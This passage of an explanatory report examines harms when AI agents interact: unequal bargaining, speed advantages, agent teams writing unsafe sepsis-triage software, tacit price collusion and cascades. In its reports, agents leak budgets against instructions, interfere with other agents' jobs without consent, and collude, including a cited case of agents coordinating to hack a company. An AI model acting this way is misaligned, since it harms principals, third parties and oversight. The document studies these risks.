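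An agent can also get a worse deal by revealing too much. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun et al., 2025), nine models negotiated over cars, electronics and real estate. Both agents knew the retail price, the seller's agent also knew the wholesale cost, and the buyer's agent had a budget. Some sellers' agents asked about the budget early on. Many buyers' agents disclosed it, despite instructions not to unless necessary, and the sellers' agents then moved their offers toward that figure, sometimes above the retail price. Buyers' agents with large budgets also tended to accept any price they could afford, so a user who sets a generous limit may overpay.

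When DeepSeek-R1 played both sides, the buyer got 6.1% off the retail price. Three weaker models got 3.0% to 5.1% off when they bought from DeepSeek-R1, and gave discounts of 11.3% to 17.4% when they sold to it. In money terms, they paid 1% to 2% more as buyers and received 7% to 14% less as sellers. These percentages mostly reflect real estate, since the average payment was about $1.4 million.

The loss that Zhu and colleagues describe as lower earnings for sellers is a fall in revenue, and profit falls by a much larger percentage. If a seller paid $80 for an item with a retail price of $100, a 6.1% discount would leave a profit of $13.90, and a 17.4% discount would leave $2.60.

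An agent that holds out for a good price may lose the sale. GPT-4o-mini made the highest profit per completed sale but closed relatively few sales, while GPT-3.5 closed many at low margins. GPT-4.1 balanced margin against number of sales and made 13.3 times GPT-3.5's total profit. Some weak buyer agents kept asking for a lower price after the seller had named its minimum, until they reached the 30-round limit without a deal.

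### Project Deal in full

Project Deal used real people and real goods to measure the effect of having a better model. In December 2025, Claude interviewed each of the 69 employees for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to trade, their prices and their preferred negotiating style. Anthropic turned the answers into instructions for each employee's agent. In two of the four parallel markets, every agent ran on Opus. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Haiku instead. The employees carried out only the trades from one all-Opus market, where the agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

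The random assignment let the researchers compare the same person or item under both models. They published these estimates in April 2026:

| Outcome | Opus compared with Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price when selling | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price when buying | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
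| Satisfaction with a deal, on a scale of 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |

The price gaps are more than 20% of the median price of $12 and 12% to 13% of the average price of $20.05. The average is the fairer comparison because the gaps are also averages. People in the all-Opus market averaged about 2.7 sales and 2.7 purchases. At that rate, having Haiku as an agent would have cost a person about $14 over the week, not counting the deals that Haiku failed to close.

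Although the models were assigned at random, the deals were not, and Anthropic acknowledges that its estimates might overstate the model's effect on price if Opus agents found better opportunities. Opus sellers got $24.18 on average from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. That $5.55 gap is more than twice the $2.45 attributed to the buyer's model in like-for-like comparisons, so much of it probably reflects differences in the items sold.

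Instructions to bargain hard had no detectable effect. Sellers who gave such instructions got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews, and the $6 difference was no longer significant after adjusting for asking price.

### Why people did not notice

The fairness ratings averaged 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a scale from 1 to 7, where 1 meant the deal had cheated one side and 7 the other. An average near 4 could mean that most deals seemed fair, or that deals unfair to one side cancelled out deals unfair to the other.

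The employees also ranked what they had bought and sold in the four markets. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results. If the model had made no difference to their preferences, a split at least this uneven would occur about 35% of the time. But even if 61% of all such users preferred their Opus results, a survey of only 28 people would detect that preference only about one time in six.

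A ranking also depends on whether people like the goods, which may matter more to them than a few dollars. One employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The participants could compare four sets of results for the same belongings, whereas an ordinary user would see only one, so if the disadvantage was hard to see here, it would be harder to see in a real market.

The setting limits how far the numbers generalise. Only 52 of the 69 volunteers finished the survey, and both models came from the same developer. The volunteers were also trading with colleagues, and one asked his agent to be nice for that reason. Companies trading for profit may use their agents more aggressively.

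### When the stronger model does not win

The advantage of a stronger model is less reliable when the agents come from different developers. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller had to agree on a quantity and a total payment, and only the buyer knew the demand for the product.

Among OpenAI's models, the stronger one did better. Against a GPT-5-mini seller, a GPT-5-mini buyer got 41.9% of the gains from trade and a GPT-5.2 buyer got 52.3%. Against a GPT-5.2 seller, the same upgrade raised the buyer's share only from 35.2% to 37.9%, so a stronger buyer helped more against the weaker seller.

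The developers' best models divided the gains very differently. This table gives the buyer's share. The figure for Qwen3-Max buying from GPT-5.2 follows from the averages Liang and Xu report.

| Buyer | GPT-5.2 sells | Gemini-3-Pro sells | Qwen3-Max sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 38% | 43% | 66% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 54% | 54% | 79% |
| Qwen3-Max | 59% | 61% | 91% |

Liang and Xu conclude that Gemini is the strongest when models from different developers meet, with 67% of the gains as a buyer. But that average includes purchases from Qwen, the weakest seller, and Qwen never bought from itself in those matches. Against each of the three sellers, Qwen got at least as large a share as any other buyer, though it did worst as a seller against every buyer. A company might therefore want one model for buying and another for selling.

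The models' opening offers may explain part of the differences between developers. Gemini typically claimed 82% to 92% of the gains in its first offer. GPT-5.2 reasoned about fair splits and covering costs, while Qwen, when selling, tended to add a margin to its costs and respond passively. The differences persisted when agents could exchange only numbers, so they do not depend entirely on persuasive language.

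Patience had a large effect too. In most of the negotiations, each round of delay reduced the value of a deal. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 kept 90% of the value per round, and one with 0.4 kept 40%. In the economist Ariel Rubinstein's standard model of alternating offers, a buyer who proposes first gets:

buyer's share = (1 − δ_S) ÷ (1 − δ_B × δ_S)

Here δ_B and δ_S are the buyer's and seller's discount factors. If the buyer is patient (δ_B = 0.9) and the seller is impatient (δ_S = 0.4), the buyer gets 0.6 ÷ 0.64, or about 94%. The seller accepts the remaining 6% because it would gain nothing by waiting a round to make its own offer.

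Liang and Xu's benchmark, which also allows for the buyer's private information, gives the patient buyer about 91% of the gains, while the LLM buyers got 71%. When the seller was the patient one, the benchmark gave the buyer 13%, while the LLM buyers got 40%. The agents split the gains more evenly than theory predicts, but patience still shifted the division by about 31 percentage points, compared with about 17 for differences in capability within a model family.

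A principal can easily change an agent's discount factor in the prompt, which changes how much the agent loses by waiting. Telling an agent to be tough mainly changes its manner, which may be why Anthropic found that instructions made little difference. Liang and Xu's agents also knew each other's discount factors, whereas in a real market the other side would have little reason to believe an agent that claimed it could wait forever.

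### The advantage of answering first

Speed gave agents no advantage in Project Deal, because the software assigned turns at random. Elsewhere, speed may matter more than the quality of an offer. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a market that Microsoft researchers simulated. Customers' agents searched for fictional restaurants and contractors, asked about prices and services, and paid for one of the proposals they received.

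Agents chose the first proposal 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the type of business, and hardly ever chose the third. The reported advantage of answering first was 10- to 30-fold, but it was only 4.5-fold when GPT-4.1 chose contractors (60% against 13.3%). The samples may have been small, since these two percentages would fit 9 and 2 choices out of 15.

An agent loses nothing by taking the first acceptable offer if the later offers are the same. Bansal and colleagues infer that slow businesses would lose even with better offers, but the test as they describe it does not compare a quick, poor offer with a slow, good one.

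Another experiment by Bansal and colleagues suggests that the habit harms customers. When agents received 100 search results instead of three, the total benefit to customers fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers suspect that agents contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted their early proposals. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they could see, so a good business might never be able to make an offer.

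These were 2025 models, and newer ones may compare offers more carefully. If they do not, merchants will have a reason to spend money on faster replies rather than better products. Small models usually respond faster than large ones, so rewarding speed could even favour the weaker agent.

Financial firms have competed on speed for years. When news makes a posted share price out of date, the trader who posted it tries to cancel it while others try to trade at the old price. The exchange handles one message at a time, so the first to arrive wins. Economists call this latency arbitrage. Ordinary market data show only the winner, but *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) used data that also included failed attempts. The data covered 2.2 billion messages to and from the London Stock Exchange over 43 trading days in 2015, according to *The Race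 to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research.

Aquilina and colleagues found about one race per minute for each share in the FTSE 100, an index of large British companies. A typical race lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and races made up about 20% of trading volume. The average race was worth only half a tick (a tick is the smallest amount by which the price can move), but they estimate that races are worth about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets. Races cost traders about 0.5 basis points, or $5 on a trade of $100,000.

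Six firms accounted for more than 80% of all wins and losses. This means a small group of firms took part in most races, not that the same firm usually won. Still, a firm without very fast equipment had little chance of joining that group.

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect something similar, which they call high-frequency negotiation, among personal assistants. The comparison has limits because the value of a used bike, unlike a stock price, does not change every millisecond. Speed would matter mainly where buyers' agents accept the first offer. A marketplace could remove the advantage of speed by collecting offers for a minute and showing them together in random order. In stock markets, Aquilina and colleagues estimate that designs without latency arbitrage would cut the cost of liquidity, roughly what investors pay to trade immediately, by 17%.

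### Access, quality and number

*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026; first posted October 2025) argues that agents differ from earlier technology because they act as delegates and compete directly with one another. A better spreadsheet, by contrast, helps its owner but does not bargain with other spreadsheets.

People can have unequal access to a usable agent, depending on price, language, skill and whether anyone offers one. Their agents may differ in quality, including intelligence, speed, reliability, access to tools and temperament. One person may also be able to run many more agents than another.

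The number of agents matters because they can search in parallel. Suppose sellers' quotes for a repair are spread evenly between $80 and $120. The lowest of n quotes will average:

expected lowest quote = 80 + 40 ÷ (n + 1)

One quote averages $100, the lowest of three averages $90, and the lowest of nine averages $84. Ninety more quotes lower the average by less than another $4. This fits Sharp and colleagues' point that adding similar agents brings diminishing returns, and that several modest agents can sometimes outperform one better agent. Returns may diminish more slowly in a task such as flooding a public consultation with comments.

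### Whether small gaps compound

Sharp and colleagues warn that early advantages may compound (the Matthew effect). Tomašev and colleagues suggest that more frequent interactions could widen the gap between users, though losses can add up without compounding.

Suppose a household spends $20,000 a year through an agent that pays 2% too much. The household loses about $400 whether the agent makes 20 purchases or 2,000. More frequent bargaining increases the loss only if more money passes through the agent. But a trader who puts all her capital into every deal and loses 2% each time has about 36% of it left after 50 deals (0.98⁵⁰).

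A household's loss could also compound if richer households can buy better agents. Suppose an agent that avoids the 2% loss costs $240 a year. The richer household, which spends $20,000, would save $160 by paying for it. The poorer one, which spends $8,000, would lose $80, so it would sensibly keep the worse agent. The gap would grow if the richer household used its savings to buy further advantages, and shrink if good agents became cheaper.

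Wealth can also concentrate when no agent bargains better than the others. *Wealth Inequality in Agent-Based Economies* (2025) studies the yard-sale model, in which simulated agents repeatedly bet part of their wealth on fair terms. An agent that gains 20% and then loses 20% ends up with 1.2 × 0.8 = 96% of what it had. Because the stakes depend on the poorer agent's wealth, these swings hurt poorer agents more, and nearly all the wealth eventually goes to one agent or a small elite. So growing inequality in a market of AI agents would not prove that better models had caused it. The paper finds that rules favouring the poorer agent in each exchange can counteract this concentration.

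*But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (2026) simulated an economy of LLM agents and found that their wealth ranking hardly changed in two weeks but shifted more over longer periods. The correlation between starting and final ranks was 0.96 after two weeks, 0.83 after 12 weeks and 0.75 after 26 weeks, though only one run lasted 26 weeks. These results do not rule out compounding, because the gap between rich and poor can grow even as the ranking changes.

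Losses from weaker agents therefore grow with the amount spent. Compounding is plausible where people reinvest their gains or use them to buy better agents, but none of these studies measures it between people with unequal LLM agents.

### Agents against platforms

Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, accept that unequal agents may create new inequalities, but argue that agents could greatly reduce the power of online platforms over their users. A person's agent could compare prices across sites, challenge unfair charges and make it easier to leave a service. Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, imagines the agents of 10,000 residents instantly forming a coalition to bargain with a factory that wants to increase its emissions. Today, people often can't do this because finding one another and agreeing on terms takes too much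 effort.

Some of the bargaining evidence supports this reply. Even GPT-3.5 got 3% off the retail price from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. A shopper may therefore do better with a weak agent than by paying the listed price, although merchants could raise their listed prices if most customers started haggling.

Platforms can also keep agents out. Amazon and other companies restrict automated access in their terms of service, and Amazon has sued the AI company Perplexity over Perplexity's shopping agents. Pattison and colleagues worry that platforms will block outside agents and steer people toward their own. They propose that anyone entitled to use a service should normally be able to use it through an agent. If platforms supply most of the agents, agents may increase platforms' power over users rather than reduce it.

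Even if Pattison and colleagues are right about platforms, the inequality between users remains. Agents could help nearly everyone against a large platform while helping people with better agents the most.

### Baseline agents and matching by capability

Sharp and colleagues discuss one proposed remedy, "universal basic agency", which would entitle all citizens to an agent good enough to be useful, even if others had better ones. A government could supply the agent or subsidise private ones, though Sharp and colleagues warn that relying on a single provider could lock people in and weaken competition.

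A modest baseline for agents might prevent most of the worst deals. In Liang and Xu's experiment, the weakest models agreed to contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for mid-tier models and none for the strongest. Ordinary software can add some protection without a better model by blocking payments that exceed the user's budget. But a baseline would not remove the price gap, since Haiku made sensible deals in Project Deal and still got worse prices than Opus.

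Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving every user's agent the same initial amount of a special currency to bid with. This would keep rich users from using their wealth to outbid poor ones, but a better agent could still get more for the same amount of currency.

Pattison and colleagues mention another proposal, which is to give agents credentials so that they deal only with others of similar capability. But equal capability does not guarantee an equal split. When Qwen3-Max bargained with itself, the buyer got 91% of the gains. Matching would probably have to use each agent's results as a buyer and as a seller rather than its general ability.

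Matching also leaves each agent with fewer partners, and a customer with a weak agent may have no alternative to a merchant with a strong one. Strong agents would have an incentive to pass as weak ones, so the scheme would need proof of which model each side is using. For routine purchases, requiring merchants to offer every agent the same price may be simpler. Haggling skill would then not affect the price, but people with good agents would lose the discounts they now get.

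## How harm arises and who bears it

Whether an agent's bad bargaining harms its principal depends on what the result is compared with. Celine probably did better by selling her bike for $38 than by keeping it, but a stronger agent got her $65. If the only comparison is with no deal, nearly any price an agent accepts will seem harmless. A better comparison is with what a competent agent would have got the principal under fair rules, although people will disagree about what is fair.

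Third parties have no agent in the interaction and never agreed to take part. They include a patient whose diagnosis depends on software that a team of agents wrote, and a driver who pays a fuel price that two stations' programs arrived at. Third parties are harmed if the agents' dealings leave them with worse health, less money or fewer opportunities than they would otherwise have had. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes recent cases in which groups of agents acted against third parties, including one in which OpenAI agents coordinated to hack another company. Third parties may also struggle to get compensation. Anita Srinivasan (2026) argues on a law journal's blog that emerging liability rules assume a single agent, whereas a primary agent may now delegate parts of a task to agents from different companies.

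The agents themselves can lose points, money or computing time, but it is much less clear that such losses are bad for them.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) classifies failures by the agents' goals and whether people want them to cooperate. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to achieve it together. Conflict occurs when agents with partly different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them and worse for none. The collapses in SovSim are an example. Collusion is cooperation that people do not want, such as sellers keeping prices high together.

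Agents can fail to coordinate even when each follows a good rule. Hammond and colleagues trained one model on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian conventions, under which they pull over to the left. The models failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations before this training and in 31 of 40 afterwards. The harm would have fallen on the person waiting for the ambulance.

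Celine's loss fits none of the three categories, which cover ways for a group to do worse than it could or to cooperate when it should not. The $38 sale was efficient, because any higher price would have cost Rowan exactly what it gained Celine. Celine was harmed by getting a small share. Hammond and colleagues discuss inequality between agents separately, under ethical implications.

### Why a team can be less safe than one agent

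Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, found that teams of agents could behave less ethically than a single agent running on the same model. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, investigated why. In their main experiments, a manager agent divided a programming job into eight parts and gave each to a coder agent. The coders could not message one another. For comparison, a single agent did the whole job. The researchers tested both arrangements with five of Anthropic's models, usually running each combination about 30 times.

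In one job, the agents wrote software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, and the instructions stated that a missed case was fatal. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis. Even software that treated 27 of them and nobody else would cost, on average:

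(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445 per patient

Staying within $1,000 meant treating at most 14 patients, so the agents had to decide how many cases to miss in order to save money.

In the other job, they wrote software to recommend 50 of 90 news articles. The recommendations were supposed to include no more than 5% misinformation and attract at least 5 million views in total. Neither target was achievable, even alone. Half of the 90 articles were misinformation, so any list of 50 had to include at least five misinformation articles, or 10%, and the 50 most viewed articles had only about 4.3 million views. This job can show how agents trade one goal against the other, but not whether they can meet either.

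With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the teams' sepsis software caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's, which means it missed 16 or 17 more patients out of 28. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In the news job, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps were 12 to 17. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) claims that more capable agents can do worse as a group when they compete for scarce resources. The sepsis results fit that pattern and the news results do not, so a company cannot predict how its team will behave from a test of one agent, or even from a different test of the same team.

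Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the social psychology term for people's tendency to help less when others could help instead. Each coder agent may test only its own part, so that none discovers that the assembled software misses patients. Or a coder may notice the problem and leave it alone because it lies outside its assigned part. This restraint is partly sensible, since an agent that rewrites other agents' work on its own initiative can also be dangerous.

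To measure these behaviours, the researchers had another model read the transcripts. It recorded whether any agent had tested the complete software, discovered harm to patients and tried to fix it. Mythos Preview teams did less of all three than the single agent, even though one agent out of nine was enough for the team to count. The researchers then calculated how much each arrangement improved on the ordinary team, before and after adjusting for the three behaviours. These are the results for the sepsis job across all five models, in percentage points of cases caught:

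| Arrangement | Improvement over the ordinary team | Improvement after adjusting for testing, discovery and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The three behaviours account for 84% of the single agent's advantage. This is good evidence for diffusion of responsibility but not proof, because testing was not randomly assigned, and agents that were more cautious for some other reason might both test more and treat more patients. The model that read the transcripts was also told how each run had ended, although it had to support its judgements with quotations. In the news job, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

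A group chat gave the coders a way to raise a problem but did not make anyone responsible for solving it. The chat helped somewhat with Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 in the sepsis job, but the average improvement was not statistically significant. Reviews by other agents were also unreliable, even when the reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. This was probably because each reviewer could approve or return only the part it was reviewing, while the fault might lie in how the parts worked together. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety and should fix any problem it saw did not close the gap either.

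The safety lead was one of the eight coders, responsible for the finished system and allowed to change any file. It therefore had both a reason to test the whole system and the authority to repair it. For the safety document, the manager wrote down the safety requirements before dividing the job. This hardly changed how often agents tested the software, but it seems to have made each coder more cautious about its own part.

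Neither measure was fully reliable alone, since the lead's effect was uneven with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.1 and the document's was modest. Together they brought teams back to the single agent's level in the sepsis job. In the news job, they brought teams close to that level with every model except Opus 4.6, which remained 8 points short. Srinivasan and colleagues found a similar benefit when teams wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. With Opus 4.1, an independent ethics lead raised the team's ethics score above that of a single consultant. All of these results come from Claude models.

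### One agent for each person or one for everyone

The coders at least shared a goal. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that each served a different user but drew on the same resource. They compared these groups with a coordinator, a single agent that received every user's request. Their 77 scenarios covered four settings, and this table gives results for three of them:

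| Setting and measure | Opus 5: coordinator | Opus 5: separate agents | Sonnet 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers sharing a computing budget: share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Programmers sharing a release deadline: share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Urgent patients at a full clinic, with details spread over several calls: share of successful bookings | 85% | 70% | 60% | 45% |

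In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged a shared meal or trip. The coordinator honoured one user's special request about twice as often as separate agents did.

The agents with a shared computing budget had to decide whose jobs mattered most, but often none of them decided. As groups grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% to 10%. Groups of four and eight rose above the coordinator's level when they were given instructions to maximise the total value and a lead with no jobs of its own.

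GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other agents' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, whereas Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so an agent can help the group by harming another agent's principal.

At the clinic, an urgent patient could get an appointment only if an agent moved someone with a routine one. Because the moved patient is a third party, Paliskara and colleagues counted a booking as successful only if the agent also found that patient a new time. Missing information was not the main cause of the agents' failures. In 80% of the cases where Opus 5 agents missed a patient whose details had arrived over several calls, at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end. Telling agents to book urgent patients the same day, act on what they heard from relatives and finish the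 booking before ending the call raised Opus 5's success rate across all the clinic scenarios from 70.5% to 95.3%. The coordinator reached 84.3% without those instructions.

The personal assistants failed for a simpler reason, because orders were often placed before messages had been read. One user might ask for only a side dish, and that user's agent nearly always passed the request on, but the agent placing the order received the message in time in only 47% to 67% of cases. Software that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages fixed 73.1% of Opus 5's failed runs, compared with 45.5% for rerunning them. Letting only a lead place the order fixed 47.4%, little more than rerunning did.

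The coordinator's advantage is unsurprising, since it sees every request and has nobody to bargain with. But it also has all the power, so users must trust it to weigh their requests fairly, and competing companies will rarely hand their affairs to the same agent. Paliskara and colleagues also caution that a leader may not be available in unplanned encounters between agents.

### When sellers' programs cooperate

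Sometimes agents cause harm by cooperating. Suppose two petrol stations each sell 50 litres an hour at 10 cents a litre above the wholesale price, so each makes €5 an hour. If station A's program raises its margin to 12 cents and station B's follows, each makes €6, assuming drivers buy as much as before.

B could instead slightly undercut A, at a margin of 11 cents, and make €11 an hour by taking every customer. If A took ten hours to respond, B would gain €50 compared with following. If A responds within an hour by returning to 10 cents, B gains only €5, which it loses after five hours at the lower margin. Fast responses therefore make undercutting less attractive. Each program can learn this by trial and error, without exchanging messages or being told to collude.

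Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, call this process tacit collusion and expect it among programs that trade electricity. They also describe a version in which a central vendor's software sets prices for several competitors. The vendor's central position gives it power over the whole market. Their example is the US litigation over RealPage, which supplies rent-setting software to landlords. As of December 2025, the plaintiffs alleged that the software used landlords' confidential data to align and inflate rents.

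Hammond and colleagues cite a 2020 working paper on German petrol stations, which began using pricing programs widely in 2017. Adoption raised margins by 9% at stations with competitors, and by 28% in markets with only two stations. Hammond and colleagues take this as strong evidence of collusion. Higher margins alone would not prove collusion, since a program could also raise them by predicting demand better. The larger rise in markets with only two stations is stronger evidence, because two sellers can follow each other's prices more easily than several can.

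Drivers bear the cost, and the law may not help them, because it is hard to say that a simple pricing program intended to collude. Agents might also collude through messages that look harmless to anyone monitoring them.

### How a cascade develops

In a cascade, one agent's action prompts others to act in ways that strengthen the original effect. The flash crash of 6 May 2010 is the standard example. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) reconstructs it from trading records and the US regulators' report.

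At 2:32 p.m., when traders were already nervous, a large investor started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The price of these contracts follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The program was set to sell at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, so it sold faster when others traded more.

High-frequency traders, whose programs trade within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and soon began to resell them. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that in the 14 seconds starting at 2:45:13, they traded over 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their holdings. Under the 9% rule, that volume alone would require the seller's program to sell roughly 2,400 more contracts. The program could not distinguish real demand from traders passing contracts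 back and forth.

Other traders bought the cheap contracts and sold the corresponding shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. By 2:45:28, the contract had fallen 5.1% in 13 minutes and less than 1% of the morning's buy orders remained. The exchange then paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices stabilised, and the contract rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes.

Many individual shares kept falling for longer. Over 20,000 trades, many for ordinary investors, were at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier. Some came from stop-loss orders, which tell a broker to sell if a price falls too far. Exchanges later cancelled these extreme trades but let less extreme ones stand.

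According to Kirilenko and colleagues, the high-frequency traders made the crash worse because their programs often take the last few contracts at the best price just before it moves, leaving slower traders with a worse price. The effect is small on a calm day, but it speeds up a fall when many people want to sell. Chilton (2010), a commissioner of the US futures regulator, wrote in *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit".

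Darius and colleagues describe a similar, hypothetical sequence in electricity trading. A favourable forecast leads some programs to buy, and the price rises slightly. Programs that follow trends then buy too, and news reports of the rise prompt more buying. Eventually the price has little to do with the cost of electricity, and a power station failure or a change in the weather can make it collapse. Programs that keep prices high through tacit collusion could strengthen the rise. The stakes could be higher than in the stock market because a grid failure can cause a blackout.

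They also warn of strong coupling, in which agents are so similar, or trust one another so much, that they copy one another's mistakes. The flash crash shows that a cascade can happen without strong coupling. The seller's program and the high-frequency traders had different aims and no reason to trust each other, but price and volume were enough to connect them.

Copying can also give a small group power over a large one. Darius and colleagues cite an experiment in which agents running on the same model had to agree on names. Once the minority using a particular name reached a critical size, the whole population adopted it. A few coordinated agents might spread a harmful convention in the same way. In another of their scenarios, agents that assess people for welfare benefits rely on one another's judgements. An early mistake about one claimant could then spread, and the agents could end up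 ranking people even though nobody designed a ranking.

### Which harms need a hierarchy or opacity

One way to tell whether a harm needs a hierarchy is to ask whether it would still occur if the same agents were not ranked. A similar test for opacity is to ask whether the harm would still occur if everyone affected saw what was happening.

| Harm | Needs a hierarchy? | Needs opacity? |
|---|---|---|
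| A king in SovSim empties the pool | Largely, since collapse was much rarer among equals | No, the others could see the pool |
| A king that lies about the pool gets a larger share | Yes | Yes |
| A principal with a weaker agent gets a worse price | No, one unequal encounter is enough | No, but opacity makes it harder to notice |
| A team writes unsafe software | No, and giving one agent more authority helped | Partly, since often no agent examined the whole |
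| Separate agents waste a shared budget | No | No |
| Sellers' programs keep prices high | No, unless a central vendor sets them | No, sellers must see each other's prices |
| A market crashes | No | Perhaps |

Most of these harms can occur between agents of equal power. Unequal power often has more effect on who bears the loss than on whether harm occurs, as when slower traders lose money to faster ones. Unequal power can also prevent harm, as long as the agent in charge does not abuse its position.

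Opacity more often prolongs a harm than causes it. A claimant who never learns that agents are copying a mistake cannot correct it. In the flash crash, other traders could not tell whether the large seller knew something alarming or was merely reducing its risk. Some might have bought sooner if they had known it was only reducing risk. Openness can also do harm. Published fuel prices help drivers find the cheapest station, but they also let each station's pricing program detect when a rival has raised its price.

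### Whether agents can be victims

Hammond and colleagues use "welfare" to mean how far a group of agents achieves its objectives, and specify that they do not mean wellbeing. An agent can fail to achieve its objectives without being harmed. When one agent stops another's computing job, the second agent fails at its task, but the researcher waiting for the results bears the loss. In a game of Chicken, the subordinate agent's score of −2 is a number that a training algorithm uses to adjust the agent's network.

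A being can be harmed in the fuller sense only if it has interests, meaning that things can go better or worse for it, perhaps because it can suffer. People disagree about whether any AI model is such a being. *Can AI 'feel' pain? Anthropic bans 'cruel' behaviour towards its models* (Business Standard, October 2026) reports that Anthropic is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, that is, whether their interests matter for their own sake. The company nevertheless banned "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward them in extreme cases. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, argues that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer.

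If Suleyman is right, every loss in an interaction between agents ultimately falls on people or other living beings. Even if he is wrong, an agent does not necessarily suffer when it sells a bike too cheaply. Someone who thinks models have interests would need to explain which events set those interests back, and whether the interests belong to the trained model or to each running copy.

Suleyman also believes that telling models during training that their welfare matters will make them very hard to control, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings, but Microsoft's AI chief thinks that's a dangerous mistake* (December 2026). This practical objection could be a reason for caution even if models can suffer, but it is not evidence that they cannot.

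## What is disclosed about interacting agents, and what disclosure changes

Nobody can detect a hierarchy from one agent's conduct alone, and the evidence needed depends on who is looking. A user like Celine would need to know what prices other people's agents got for similar goods and which model each agent runs on. A developer would need to know which agents can overrule others and whose proposals the group adopts. An outside assessor would need both kinds of evidence from every organisation involved. Another agent might need only its counterpart's identity and past conduct or, in theory, its code.

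### What users and outside assessors can find out

Users and outsiders depend mostly on what developers publish. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code and Microsoft Copilot Studio. The researchers looked for 45 pieces of information about each agent, 1,350 in all, and found nothing for 227. A University of Cambridge press release of 20 February 2026, *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, gives the number as 198.

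By either count, most of the information was available, but the gaps are concentrated in safety. Staufer and colleagues found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries on safety, or 56%, compared with about 8% of the other entries. Even where they found something, the entries average only 14 words.

They found no documented default for 21 of the 30 agents on whether the agent tells people it is automated. The other nine do not necessarily identify themselves. Companies that sell agents to businesses, for instance, generally let the business decide what to tell its customers. Websites also have trouble recognising agents. Seven agents publish stable identifiers that a website can check, while six present themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or local connection. Only ChatGPT Agent signs its requests cryptographically.

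A user like Rowan also cannot tell which model he is dealing with just from knowing that the other party is automated. Nine of the 30 products let customers choose among models from several developers, so he may not be able to identify the model even from the product's name.

An outside assessor faces larger gaps. Staufer and colleagues found no internal safety results for 25 of the agents and no information on third-party testing for 23. Only four agents had their own system card, which describes how the developer evaluated the agent as well as the model inside it. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, 13 of the agents operate at the highest levels of autonomy, and of those 13, only these four have published safety evaluations of the agent. A card for a single agent also wouldn't show whether it regularly gains an advantage over weaker agents.

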